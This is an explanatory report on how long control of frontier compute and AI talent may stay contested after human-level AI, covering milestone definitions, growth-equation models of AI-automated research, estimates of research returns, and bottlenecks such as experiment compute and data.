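# How Long Control of Compute and Talent Stays Contested After Human-Level AI

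## When the period starts and when it ends

Human-level AI is AI that can do nearly all cognitive work about as well as skilled people. Many writers use AGI (artificial general intelligence) to mean roughly the same thing. Superintelligence is AI far beyond the best human experts, or beyond large human organisations, at nearly all such work. The transition period is the time between the two. Estimates of its length have ranged from minutes to centuries, and the length matters because it limits what governments, companies and researchers can do before superintelligence arrives.

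The most capable AI systems, often called frontier AI, depend on a few scarce resources that rivals compete for, above all compute. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study from the research organisation RAND (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), uses "compute" to mean the processing power, hardware and capacity needed to develop and run AI. Know-how is also scarce, and much of it is in the heads of a small number of researchers. Once AI can do skilled people's work, control of compute and know-how becomes far more valuable, and it may take years to become clear who will keep it. Control is settled when no rival can change who controls frontier compute and know-how by buying, building, hiring, copying or lawmaking.

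### Two clocks

The contested period starts when human-level AI arrives and ends when control of compute and talent is settled. Most writing on takeoff speed, meaning how fast AI capability rises around and beyond human level, concerns only the time from human-level AI to superintelligence. The two periods need not end at the same time, and two invented cases show why.

Suppose a company trains a human-level AI in January. Copies of it take over the company's research, and by October the company has superintelligence. But two competitors own about as many chips and are five months behind. One of them hired away a third of the company's research staff over the summer, a foreign intelligence service has copied the model, and the national legislature is debating whether to put the whole industry under a public agency. The transition period from human-level AI to superintelligence lasted nine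 months, but nobody can say in October who will control the chips in three years.

Suppose that human-level AI arrives in a country whose government already controls the only factories able to make advanced chips. Within fourteen months the government merges the AI companies into one authority, puts their researchers under contract and cuts off every foreign rival's supply of chips. After that, no one can dislodge it. But progress is slow because each improvement takes long experiments and the authority permits few of them, so superintelligence comes nine years later.

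In the company's case, rivals keep competing for chips and talent after superintelligence exists, possibly with its help. In the government's case, a single authority decides how the remaining nine years go. A forecast of the transition period alone is not enough to distinguish between these cases.

Both ways of measuring the period can give odd results. If someone already has exclusive control of the chips and know-how before human-level AI arrives, a period that ends when control is settled has zero length. A period that ends when superintelligence arrives may last a very long time. In some simulations by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, AI-driven progress stalls and resumes only when developers add more computing power.

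### Where people place the start and the end

The best-known scale comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. As the online reading guide *Superintelligence 6* summarises it, a slow takeoff from human-level AI to superintelligence lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Bostrom chose these ranges with regard to what people could still do in the time available. Cotton-Barratt and Ord, writing at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, count days to months as fast and years or decades as slow, so they would call a six-month takeoff fast where Bostrom would call it moderate. They also offer a second possible end point, when AI does almost all economically productive work. That could come well after the first superintelligent system if firms are slow to use it.

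Forecasters who build quantitative models need sharper thresholds. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) largely replaces the term AGI with a sequence of milestones, the early ones all about AI research itself. The first is the Automated Coder. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) describe it as AI that the leading company would rather keep for coding than keep its human software engineers. The next is the Superhuman AI Researcher, or SAR. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) place SAR roughly at the point where a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.

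Top-Expert-Dominating AI, or TED-AI, matches or beats the best human specialists in nearly every kind of cognitive work. In the AI Futures Project's thought experiment, such a system could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States if it had the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare. It need not do all these jobs at once, but it must be able to do any tenth of them using half of the country's AI computing power.

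The last milestone in the sequence is artificial superintelligence (ASI), which is twice as far above the best humans as they are above the median professional, measured in standard deviations. If the best person in a field is the best of a thousand, that person is about 3.1 standard deviations above the median. ASI would be another 6.2 above that person, or about 9.3 above the median, a level that roughly one person in a hundred billion billion would reach by chance.

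Researchers at Google DeepMind define both the start and the end of the period differently. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) use AGI for a system at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. They use superintelligence for a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working for ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and that finishes in perhaps a tenth of the time. A system at expert level across the board, which is about where TED-AI sits, falls between the two. Genewein and colleagues think of intelligence as a continuum and do not claim that either threshold is a natural boundary. They also expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks already, so even the start of the period will look gradual rather than fall on a clear date.

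The same sequence of events can give a period several times longer or shorter, depending on which of these milestones mark its start and end. In one hypothetical history, AI reaches the median human level in month 0, the Automated Coder in month 6, SAR in month 14, TED-AI in month 24, the AI Futures Project's definition of ASI in month 33 and DeepMind's in month 50.

| Clock starts at | Clock stops at | Stated length |
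|---|---|---|
| SAR | TED-AI | 10 months |
| TED-AI | ASI (AI Futures Project) | 9 months |
| Automated Coder | ASI (AI Futures Project) | 27 months |
| AGI (Genewein and colleagues) | ASI (Genewein and colleagues) | 50 months |

In Cotton-Barratt and Ord's terms, the same history would count as fast by the second row and slow by the last. The order of the early milestones is also uncertain, because AI might automate coding before or after it reaches the median human level at other tasks.

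Published forecasts also depend on the milestone. Sarma and colleagues cite a large survey of AI researchers whose median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. They attribute much of the apparent disagreement in the field to differing definitions, and to some forecasters meaning a technical capability while others mean its deployment or the transformation of society. This doesn't explain all of the disagreement, since people with similar training who look at the same data still reach very different conclusions. The effect of a policy also depends on the milestone. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, modelled a fixed delay of 60 to 90 days before developers may use a new frontier model to develop its successors. In his model, the delay postponed SAR by about two months and TED-AI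 by three and a half to five months.

The meanings of these labels also change over time. AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast*, which the same group published in 2025 with its scenario of that name, required a SAR to do the best human researcher's job faster, and cheaply enough to run in many copies. Specifically, it had to match a company's best researchers if they were thirty times faster and thirty times as numerous. The later definition drops both multipliers, so SAR arrives sooner and the period from SAR to superintelligence looks longer, even if AI progress itself is no different.

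Two further distinctions are easy to miss in forecasts. The first is between AI that can perform a task and AI that can automate it. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, counts a task as automated only when there is enough computing power to run copies in place of everyone who now does it. Davidson's main measure starts well below human level, at the automation of 20% of cognitive tasks. The second distinction is between AI research and everything else. SAR is a threshold in one profession, so a forecast that stops there leaves out the step to TED-AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, points out that this is exactly the step sceptics of short timelines dispute, because data from other fields may be slow to collect.

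If human-level AI means AI that matches skilled people, the threshold lies between DeepMind's median human and TED-AI's top expert. The charts in the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* equate AGI with TED-AI, so they put the start of the period a little late by that standard. Since that update, the AI Futures Project has also made its forecasts conditional on development going as fast as is technically feasible, which excludes any delay that governments or companies might deliberately add.

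### What goes into frontier AI

In Bostrom's model of takeoff, a system's intelligence grows at a rate equal to the effort applied to improving it divided by the difficulty of improving it. That effort has several components, and when the period starts and when it ends both depend on them.

AI developers use chips in three ways. Some chips train models, in long runs that set the weights, the billions of numbers that make up a model. Others run experiments, which are smaller trials that show researchers which changes to the method are worth including in the next big run. The rest run finished models for customers and, increasingly, for the developer's own research. A chip can do only one of these jobs at a time. The AI Futures Model makes this trade-off explicit by allotting 5% of a company's computing power to an Automated Coder and 1% to a SAR's research work. Even a very large number of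 AI coders would then have to wait for chips to run their experiments, so further gains in coding matter less and less in the model.

Researchers judge which experiments to run and what to learn from them, a skill the field calls research taste. Until AI has this skill, the people who have it are scarce and can change employers. Their work produces algorithms, the methods for training and running models. Controlling algorithms is very different from controlling chips because a rival can copy an algorithm while the owner still has it.

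Legal authority matters too, though growth models usually leave it out. A developer with full data centres can do little if the state forbids it to run them. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, proposed in November 2026 that the US government should be able to block the training, internal use and release of frontier models. Lifland agrees, and expects disputes over judgement calls whoever holds that power.

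Effective compute combines the chips and the algorithms in one figure: physical computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that run on it. Davidson's illustration is that one operation with the software of 2025 may be worth ten with the software of 2020. For a year's growth, Genewein and colleagues take three trends of the past decade. Hardware gives about 1.5 times as much computing per dollar each year, spending on it grows about 2.5 times, and algorithms become about three times as efficient. So

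1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25,

which they round down to ten. The first two factors are physical and come to 3.75. A developer whose stock of chips was frozen would still gain the factor of three, and a rival who stole the year's algorithms would gain it without buying a single chip.

The figure is less certain than it looks. It would double if algorithmic progress were sixfold a year, a higher estimate, instead of threefold. Saying that one algorithm is three times as efficient as another also requires an agreed measure of capability, to determine when two models are equally capable. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* raises this problem and doubts that a single number for training compute still determines what a model can do.

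### A test for settled control

The clock for control needs a finishing line that an observer could check. Start by naming the present holders of frontier compute and know-how. Then take each rival in turn, including the governments that have power over the holders, and ask:

- Could it buy its way in, through chips, rented computing power or the purchase of a leading company?
- Could it build enough chip factories, data centres and models of its own?
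- Could it hire the people who know how the frontier systems work?
- Could it copy the weights or the methods, by theft or by working them out again?
- Could it make or enforce a law that moves control to someone else?

Control is still contested if at least one rival is able to end it, whether or not that rival has tried. For example, a company's control is contested if a government has the power to take the company over, even if the government has so far chosen not to. Slow routes also count, unless the holder could block them before the rival finishes. A chip factory that takes six years to build is a threat if the holder can do nothing about it in that time.

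Control can be settled under this test without a single winner. For example, it is settled if two states each hold half of the world's frontier compute and neither can shift the boundary. A large lead alone is not enough. A decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead that would let its holder dominate all rivals, might be enough, but a company that is a year ahead can fail the test just because rivals can copy its work. Lifland and colleagues judged in November 2026 that if American companies trained a SAR in the near future, China could probably steal the training recipe and perhaps the weights.

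In the invented cases, the company fails in October on at least hiring, copying and law, while the government passes after fourteen months. The government's result would still need rechecking as AI improved. A rival whose human engineers could not design a competitive chip might manage it with an AI far better than they are, and a holder that could not protect its weights from theft might learn to do so the same way.

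## How AI research done by AI sets the length

The transition period will be short if AI progress speeds up once AI does the research, and long if it slows down. Either could happen, because better models speed up research but each discovery leaves fewer easy ones to make. A software-driven intelligence explosion is researchers' term for a self-sustaining acceleration that comes from better software alone, with a fixed stock of chips. Eth and Davidson argued in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that one is plausible, and much of the later work measures or disputes the quantities in their argument.

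### The loop

A company with a model that can do every part of an AI researcher's job could run as many copies as its chips allow. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate roughly how many that might be. OpenAI has enough chips to generate about 10 trillion tokens (pieces of words) a day, and models working on research tasks for up to eight hours produced about 500,000 tokens each. That gives a workforce equal to about 20 million researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million if the token count per working day is off by a factor of ten. The leading companies employ thousands. The estimate assumes that expert-level AI costs about as much to run as the models of 2026, but it may cost far more at first. In an example from Eth and Davidson, AI systems need thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought,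 so ten million of them would do only as much as a few thousand people.

The copies look for better software, which includes the model's design, training method, data and surrounding tools. Some improvements let the same chips run more copies, and others make each copy a better researcher. The company then uses the improved model for the next round of research, so that round starts with a larger or more able workforce.

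When AI takes over AI research from a few thousand people, there is a one-time jump in research effort and therefore in the pace of progress. The pace may then keep rising or fall back, and the growth models are mainly about which of these happens.

AI can also help design better chips, but this loop is slower because factories have to make the chips and someone has to build data centres for them. Chan and colleagues point out that this usually takes years, while a company can use a software improvement in its own research almost immediately. In the contest over control, a rival that needs three years to build a chip factory gets nothing from it during an 18-month transition period.

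### The growth equation

Most models of the loop start from a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = δ · R^λ · A^(1−β)

- A is the quality of AI software, for example how much research a chip can do with it.
- dA/dt is the speed at which A rises.
- R is research effort, meaning the number of researchers, human or AI, adjusted for how productive they are.
- δ (delta) is a constant for the productivity of a unit of effort.
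- λ (lambda) describes how much extra researchers add when they work at the same time. At λ = 1, twice as many make progress twice as fast. Below 1, they partly duplicate each other's work.
- β (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find as software improves.

If R is constant, the growth rate of A falls as A rises, because β is above zero. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, recounts Jones's explanation for why technology still grew steadily: better technology supported a growing population, which kept supplying more researchers.

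AI researchers can multiply much faster. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many of them, so research effort is proportional to A. Writing R = kA and putting this into the equation gives

dA/dt = c · A^(1+λ−β), with c = δ · k^λ.

Dividing by A gives the growth rate, or pace:

g = c · A^(λ−β).

What happens next depends on whether λ is larger than β. Most writers express this as the returns to research effort, r = λ/β, which is roughly how many times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

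- If r is below 1, ideas get harder to find faster than the AI workforce grows, and the pace falls.
- If r is exactly 1, the two effects cancel and software keeps growing at a constant rate.
- If r is above 1, the workforce grows faster than the difficulty, and the pace rises for as long as r stays there.

Eth and Davidson illustrate this with a single AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Two papers are enough to double efficiency, so after two months the same chips run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18, they take three months and four and a half months, so progress slows. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, it takes a month and a half, and later doublings get shorter still. The pace stays constant if each doubling takes exactly twice as many papers as the last.

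### Why full automation is not enough

A machine able to design better machines might not lead to an intelligence explosion, though the mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that it "unquestionably" would. In the growth equation, full automation ties research effort to A but does not change β. If β is larger than λ, progress at a company with no human researchers will still slow down.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, make the same point without assuming that λ and β are constant. In their models, acceleration sustains itself if a 1% rise in algorithmic efficiency increases the monthly gain in efficiency by more than 1%. They also roughly estimate the loop's current strength using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. For acceleration to sustain itself, they find, a one-point gain on the index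 would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Since the launch of coding agents, a one-point gain has made it about 9% more productive, though they see signs that this effect is growing.

In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), the mathematician Mikhail Burtsev describes a similar threshold using a "reproduction number" like the one for an epidemic. The number is the boost that better AI gives to later research, multiplied by the share of that boost that survives testing and deployment, and divided by the rate at which research gets harder. When it is above 1, small improvements lead to larger ones. More money or staff can speed up research without changing this number, so fast progress is poor evidence that AI self-improvement sustains itself. A company can also cross the threshold before anyone notices research speeding up.

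Burtsev extends the model to several organisations, which connects the pace of progress to the contest for know-how. Suppose an improvement worth 1 at either of two companies leads to 0.7 of further improvement at the same company and 0.5 at the other, which reads its papers and hires its staff. Neither company would accelerate alone, because 0.7 is below 1. Together they would accelerate, because each improvement worth 1 leads to a total of 1.2 across both companies. In that case, a company that stopped its ideas from leaking might protect its lead and also lengthen the transition.

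### A worked example

With a few simplifying assumptions, r translates directly into time. Hold the stock of chips fixed, set λ to 1 and let AI labour grow in proportion to A. Then β = 1/r and g = c · A^(1−1/r). Because A itself grows at the rate g, the pace changes according to

dg/dt = (1 − 1/r) · g²,

and the solution is

g(t) = g0 / (1 − (1 − 1/r) · g0 · t),

where g0 is the pace at the start and t is the time in years.

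For the starting pace, take software that improves sixfold a year. This figure comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, December 2025). Chan and colleagues state the same estimate as a doubling of training efficiency every 4.5 months from software alone, and 2^(12/4.5) is about 6.3. As a continuous growth rate, sixfold a year is g0 = ln 6, or about 1.79. The pace is ten times as high when the bottom of the fraction has fallen to 0.1, so

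t = 0.9 / ((1 − 1/r) · g0).

At r = 1.5 that is 0.9 / (0.333 × 1.79), or about a year and a half.

To work out the length of the transition period from a tenfold pace, one also needs the distance from human-level AI to superintelligence, which nobody knows. The last column below uses an assumed distance of five years of progress at the starting pace, a gain in software of 6^5, or about 7,800-fold.

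| r | Time to a tenfold pace | Software gain by then | Time to cover the five-year distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | never | – | 59 years |
| 0.9 | never | – | 8.6 years |
| 1.0 | never | – | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 3.0 years | 1,000,000-fold | 2.6 years |
| 1.5 | 1.5 years | 1,000-fold | 1.6 years |
| 1.9 | 1.1 years | 130-fold | 1.2 years |

The length of the contested period is very sensitive to r near 1 and much less so at higher values. Raising r from 0.9 to 1.2 shortens the period by six years, while raising it from 1.5 to 1.9 shortens it by about five months. The unknown distance also matters less when r is high. At r = 1.5, doubling that distance from five years of progress to ten adds only about a month.

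The starting pace matters too, and today's may be too low, because research effort would jump when AI took over. Eth and Davidson suppose for illustration that software doubles every month at that point. That would make every time in the table 4.6 times shorter, and at r = 1.5 the tenfold pace would arrive in about four months. A value of r below 1 doesn't guarantee a long transition period either, because software could improve a lot even as progress slowed. At r = 0.7, the doublings after the first take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, and software still improves about 30-fold in a bit under a year.

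Chan and colleagues do a similar calculation and get about 17 months to a tenfold pace. They use λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which are averages of estimates by Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. Each doubling then takes 76% as long as the one before. Nine doublings are enough to raise the pace more than tenfold, and if the first takes 4.5 months, the total is

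4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months.

The continuous formula gives about 15 months for the same values. The results differ mostly because Chan and colleagues assume the first doubling takes the full 4.5 months, although the pace is already rising by then.

This agrees well with the table's year and a half, but partly by luck. Their values imply r = 1.39. With that r and an initial doubling time of 4.5 months, the table's method would give 21 months. Their time is shorter because their λ is above 1, which means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the speed of progress. Jones's model usually rules this out, on the grounds that people working in parallel get in each other's way. If λ were 0.5 with the same r, reaching the tenfold pace would take about three and a half years. So r determines whether progress accelerates, and λ has a large effect on how quickly. All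 these times also assume that nothing else slows the loop, such as a shortage of chips for experiments, a lack of data or tasks that AI can't yet do.

### How large r is

Researchers estimate r by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. Ho and Whitfill did this for computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and language models. They measured research effort by counting published papers in OpenAlex, a database of scholarly work. They measured software quality using existing estimates of efficiency gains, assuming a steady rate of progress. They then used Bayesian statistics to fit Jones's equation to these data.

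The central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9. The estimate for language models is 1.89, and its 90% interval, from 1.07 to 3.21, is the only one entirely above 1. The estimate for computer vision is 1.26, with an interval from 0.73 to 2.09. The interval for reinforcement learning runs from 0.38 to 2.71.

Ho and Whitfill acknowledge that their data are weak. A count of papers on language leaves out ideas from other fields, such as the work in computer vision that inspired a type of connection used in the Transformer, the design behind modern language models. It also leaves out the work of the many people who train models but publish nothing. For output, they had only average growth rates, so they could not tell whether progress had sped up, as it may have when reasoning models arrived.

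They also tried a second measure of effort, based on OpenAI's staff and spending on computing from 2022 to 2025. In continuous annual rates, staff grew by 0.85, spending on computing by 1.3 and software efficiency by 1.1. If computing counts for two thirds of research input and staff for one third, input grew by about 1.15 a year and r is 1.1/1.15, or 0.96, just below the threshold. This estimate leaves out everything OpenAI learned from outside researchers. Ho and Whitfill add that if experiments need ever more chips, a fixed supply could cut the effective value of r to a third.

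Chan and colleagues point out that the estimates are also based on the computing power needed to train a model, while the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on the computing power needed to run each one. The estimates come from years when computing power was growing fast, and some improvements pay off only in very large training runs, so r would probably be lower with a fixed stock of chips. But most estimates leave out gains made after the main training run, such as better tools for the model to use, which makes them too low. Eth and Davidson thought these gains might double r and new capabilities might double it again. Their best guess was that r is between about 1 and 4, but they stressed that this was very uncertain.

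A more recent paper, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026), puts r at 1.07, almost exactly at the threshold, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. It relies mainly on the cost of running models, and divides growth in efficiency, 0.92 a year, by growth in research staff, 0.86 a year. The efficiency figure pools four measurements that differ widely. Dividing each of them, and the sixfold estimate, by 0.86 shows how much r depends on which measurement is used.

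| What became more efficient | Gain per year | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| Training language models, counting only gains that don't depend on scale | 1.1-fold | 0.1 |
| Training image classifiers | 2.5-fold | 1.1 |
| Training language models, 2012–2023 | 2.7-fold | 1.2 |
| Running models at a fixed score on graduate-level science questions | 3.2-fold | 1.4 |
| Training efficiency in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | sixfold | 2.1 |

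Higher published figures measure something else. According to the research group Epoch AI, the price of AI is falling 13-fold a year, but that price also reflects cheaper chips and sellers' margins. The LessWrong forum post *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* concerns catching up with existing capabilities, which is weak evidence of how fast the leading company can discover new ones.

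In Tadepalli's simulations, a software-driven intelligence explosion occurs in 49% of cases. This figure depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs, so it is not a forecast. The simulations suggest that the rate of efficiency growth is the input most worth measuring, because knowing its true value would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than knowing all the other inputs together. On present evidence, r is about as likely to be a little below 1 as to be well above it.

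### Whether the acceleration can last

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that sustained accelerating growth is an extraordinary claim without evidence to match. He thinks the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, bottlenecks and physical limits count against it.

The parameter r already allows for ideas getting harder to find. If r is above 1, research effort has grown fast enough to make up for it. But r is measured from past progress, and the argument for an explosion requires r to stay above 1 while software improves far beyond anything yet seen. Eth and Davidson accept that r must eventually fall, because there is a limit to what a fixed set of chips can do.

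Another reply is that, for the transition period, accelerating growth only has to last until superintelligence. The worked formula reaches infinity after a finite time, about 20 months at r = 1.5, and Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this to happen. But accelerating growth could still be a good description over a limited range, just as exponential growth describes the start of many processes well even though they all level off.

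It is unclear how much room there is for improvement. Eth and Davidson compare AI with the brain. If a brain performs 10^15 operations a second and takes about 30 years, or 10^9 seconds, to reach productive adulthood, its "training" takes about 10^24 operations. Training the largest AI models of early 2025 took nearly 10^26, so matching the brain's efficiency would be roughly a hundredfold gain. They see no reason to think that the brain is the limit. A hundredfold gain is almost enough for a tenfold pace at r = 1.9, but at r = 1.2 the same pace requires a millionfold gain. The objection is therefore strongest when r is only slightly above 1.

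The equation also treats improvement as continuous, but each cycle of the loop takes time. Ord shows that growth can therefore reach infinity in finite time only if the cycles shorten so quickly that infinitely many fit into that time. If cycles have any minimum length, such as a month, growth can still be faster than exponential but never becomes infinite.

The delay matters long before that point. Chan and colleagues note that large training runs can take three months or more. If each generation of AI in the r = 1.5 example works for three months before its successor replaces it, the five-year distance takes about two and a half years instead of 1.6. In a July 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, the economist Phil Trammell argues that even with millions of virtual researchers, progress may also be capped by how well they can divide up the work and combine the results.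 Jones's equation has no such cap, so it allows any amount of progress in five minutes if there are enough researchers.

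## What slows the feedback loop

Jones's equation has a single input, research effort. AI research also requires chips for experiments, training data and time for long training runs to finish, and AI may be unable to do some of the research tasks. Any of these could slow progress even if r is above 1.

### Compute for experiments

Most of a developer's research chips run experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent 10% of its 2024 research and development compute on the final training of models it released, and 90% on other training runs. If the number of researchers rises a hundredfold while the number of chips stays fixed, each researcher can run a hundredth as many experiments.

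How much this matters depends on whether extra thought can make up for missing experiments. Economists call two inputs substitutes if more of one can largely replace the other. For example, a bigger team might need fewer experiments because it plans each one more carefully. Inputs are complements if more of one is of little use without more of the other. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), is above 1 for substitutes and below 1 for complements.

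Suppose that compute K and labour L both start at 1 and count equally. The standard formula for research effort is then

effort = (½ · K^((σ−1)/σ) + ½ · L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1)).

At σ = 1 this becomes the square root of K × L, and at σ = 0 it becomes the smaller of K and L. In the table, K stays at 1 while the number of researchers increases.

| σ | Effort with 100 times the researchers | Effort with 10,000 times the researchers |
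|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 10 | 100 |
| 2 | 30 | 2,550 |

If compute and labour are complements, a fixed stock of chips soon limits research effort. Progress can then accelerate only if ideas get easier to find as software improves, and in that case human researchers alone would have been enough to start an explosion. At σ = 1, r has to be above 2 in this example for progress to accelerate, because labour counts for only half of effort. If compute and labour are substitutes, r above 1 is enough.

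At r = 1.5, the five-year distance in the earlier worked example took 1.6 years. If chips entirely limit research effort (σ = 0) and their number never grows, the same distance takes more than 300 years. More realistically, the number of research chips might grow 3.3-fold a year, the rate Cunningham and colleagues give for the total stock of AI chips. The pace of progress then stays at 1.5 × ln 3.3, or about 1.79. This happens to be the starting pace, so the distance takes five years.

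Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from 27 observations of spending by OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese developer DeepSeek, each covering one company in one year between 2014 and 2024. In their model, companies minimise costs, so they buy more compute per employee when wages rise relative to the price of compute. A 1% rise in relative wages increases compute per employee by σ%, and σ is higher when compute is a better replacement for staff.

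The analysis used two measures of compute. Measuring it as the amount of processing gave a σ of 2.58 (standard error 0.34). Measuring it as the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models gave −0.10 (standard error 0.18). A negative σ is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, so labour and large experiments look like near-perfect complements.

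The answers differ because chips got cheaper while large experiments got more expensive. If processing costs a tenth as much as before but the largest training runs use a thousand times as much of it, an experiment at that scale costs a hundred times as much. Over the decade, companies moved spending from staff to compute. If they wanted processing, they were switching to something that had become cheaper, as people do with substitutes. If they wanted large experiments, they were spending a growing share of their budgets on something whose price was rising faster than wages, which suggests they could not do without it.

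Neither estimate deserves much weight. If the first version were right, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed the result, but it did. Calculating compute prices another way also lowers the first estimate from above 1 to 0.89, though Whitfill and Wu call the results qualitatively similar. The second version has a worse data problem. Whitfill and Wu lacked figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of large experiments constant. Being wrong by the same proportion every year would not affect the estimate, but the true ratio may well have changed over a decade.

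The dispute is therefore about whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models. More efficient algorithms don't resolve it, because they reduce the compute needed for experiments and full training runs in the same proportion. Better extrapolation from small experiments would help only if it kept improving. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate from very small models. But Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that algorithmic progress in the main training run has been 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale and only 1.5-fold at small scale, so small experiments would have missed part of it. They suggest the gap may exist because researchers expected more chips every year and looked for methods suited to larger numbers of chips.

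Cunningham and colleagues consider Whitfill and Wu's findings inconclusive and propose a direct test that would give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute and compare their progress. Using AI labour would make the test cheaper. An even cheaper option would be to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the compute or both. Cunningham and colleagues also report indirect evidence from OpenAI, where the share of research compute spent on running AI for internal coding grew 100-fold in six months, according to a July 2026 announcement. The company evidently thought more AI labour was worth giving up some experiments, though the share may have started from almost nothing.

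### Long training runs

In the earlier worked example, waiting three months for each new generation of AI lengthened the transition from 1.6 years to about 2.5 years. Chan and colleagues describe two ways around the wait. A company can keep improving a model it has already trained, for example with further training on particular skills, so its AI workforce improves between large training runs. It can also use efficiency gains to reach a given level of capability with a shorter run. They think it is unclear how much either can help.

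Shorter training runs become more attractive as progress speeds up. On a fixed set of chips, halving the length of a run halves its computing power, and software must become twice as efficient to compensate. If software efficiency improves sixfold a year, it doubles every 4.6 months, so a company that halved a three-month run would save six weeks but give up 4.6 months of progress. At ten times that pace, efficiency doubles every two weeks, and the same cut would save six weeks but give up only two weeks of progress. The company would then benefit from halving its runs until they lasted about a month. Long training runs are therefore likely to delay the start of an acceleration more than its later stages.

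### Data

Chan and colleagues cite a forecast that after 2028 the supply of internet data will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. People may also find it hard to write useful demonstrations for AI that is better than they are.

Developers increasingly get around limits on training data by having models generate their own. A model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the answers, and the model learns from the successes. This works well in mathematics and coding, where checking is fast. Much of AI research is similar, because an AI can change a training method, run it and measure the result. In biology, checking an answer may require a slow and expensive laboratory experiment.

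Genewein and colleagues point out that models trained repeatedly on their own unfiltered output can stop improving or get worse. To avoid this, the output has to be better than the model's first attempts, for instance because the model used extra computing power to search for a good answer. DeepMind's AlphaZero became superhuman at chess and Go this way. Producing such data takes chips, so a company with a fixed stock of them has fewer left for experiments.

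A lack of data could also make progress uneven. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from the broad ones that matter to the economy. The feedback loop depends only on the narrow ones, so algorithms could improve faster and faster while AI remained mediocre at work that is hard to check. In the AI Futures Project's terms, a company might reach SAR early and then take years to reach TED-AI.

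### Tasks AI cannot yet do

If AI speeds up only some of the work, the rest soon accounts for most of the time and cost. For example, if training a model involves two processes of equal cost and AI makes one of them a thousand times cheaper, the total cost falls by just under half. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt, meaning progress that stalls unless AI also starts to improve the other process.

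Tadepalli models AI research as many tasks that complement each other. Capability is the share of these tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much of that work AI does per unit of compute. Tadepalli holds the stock of chips and the number of human researchers fixed. In this model, a software-driven intelligence explosion requires both capability and efficiency to improve fast enough, and neither can make up for the other.

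If efficiency is all that improves, people become the bottleneck. They can leave the automated tasks to AI and concentrate on the rest, but this raises total output only up to a limit. With Tadepalli's main value for how well one task can replace another (0.61), unlimited AI labour could raise research output about sixfold if AI could do half the tasks, and about 370-fold if it could do 90%.

If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more tasks. If a company's chips can do the work of 10,000 researchers, its total output can't exceed that plus the work of its human staff, however many tasks AI learns.

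The paper measures capability by time horizon, a metric from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs to do tasks that the model completes half of the time. Time horizons have doubled every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli infers from the lengths of the tasks in METR's test that each doubling automates about 60% of the research work people still do. Better software accounts for 46% of the growth in time horizons. The rest comes from more computing power, which doesn't count here because the stock of chips is fixed.

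The results have the same form as r, with a threshold of 1. The efficiency returns are the paper's estimate of r given earlier.

| | Main estimate | 95% interval | Simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Both | – | – | 49% |

In 37% of simulations, capability improves fast enough but efficiency does not, while the reverse happens in 7%. Hard-to-automate tasks are therefore the less likely obstacle in this model. Even if no task could replace another, capability returns would be about 1.35 with Tadepalli's other main values.

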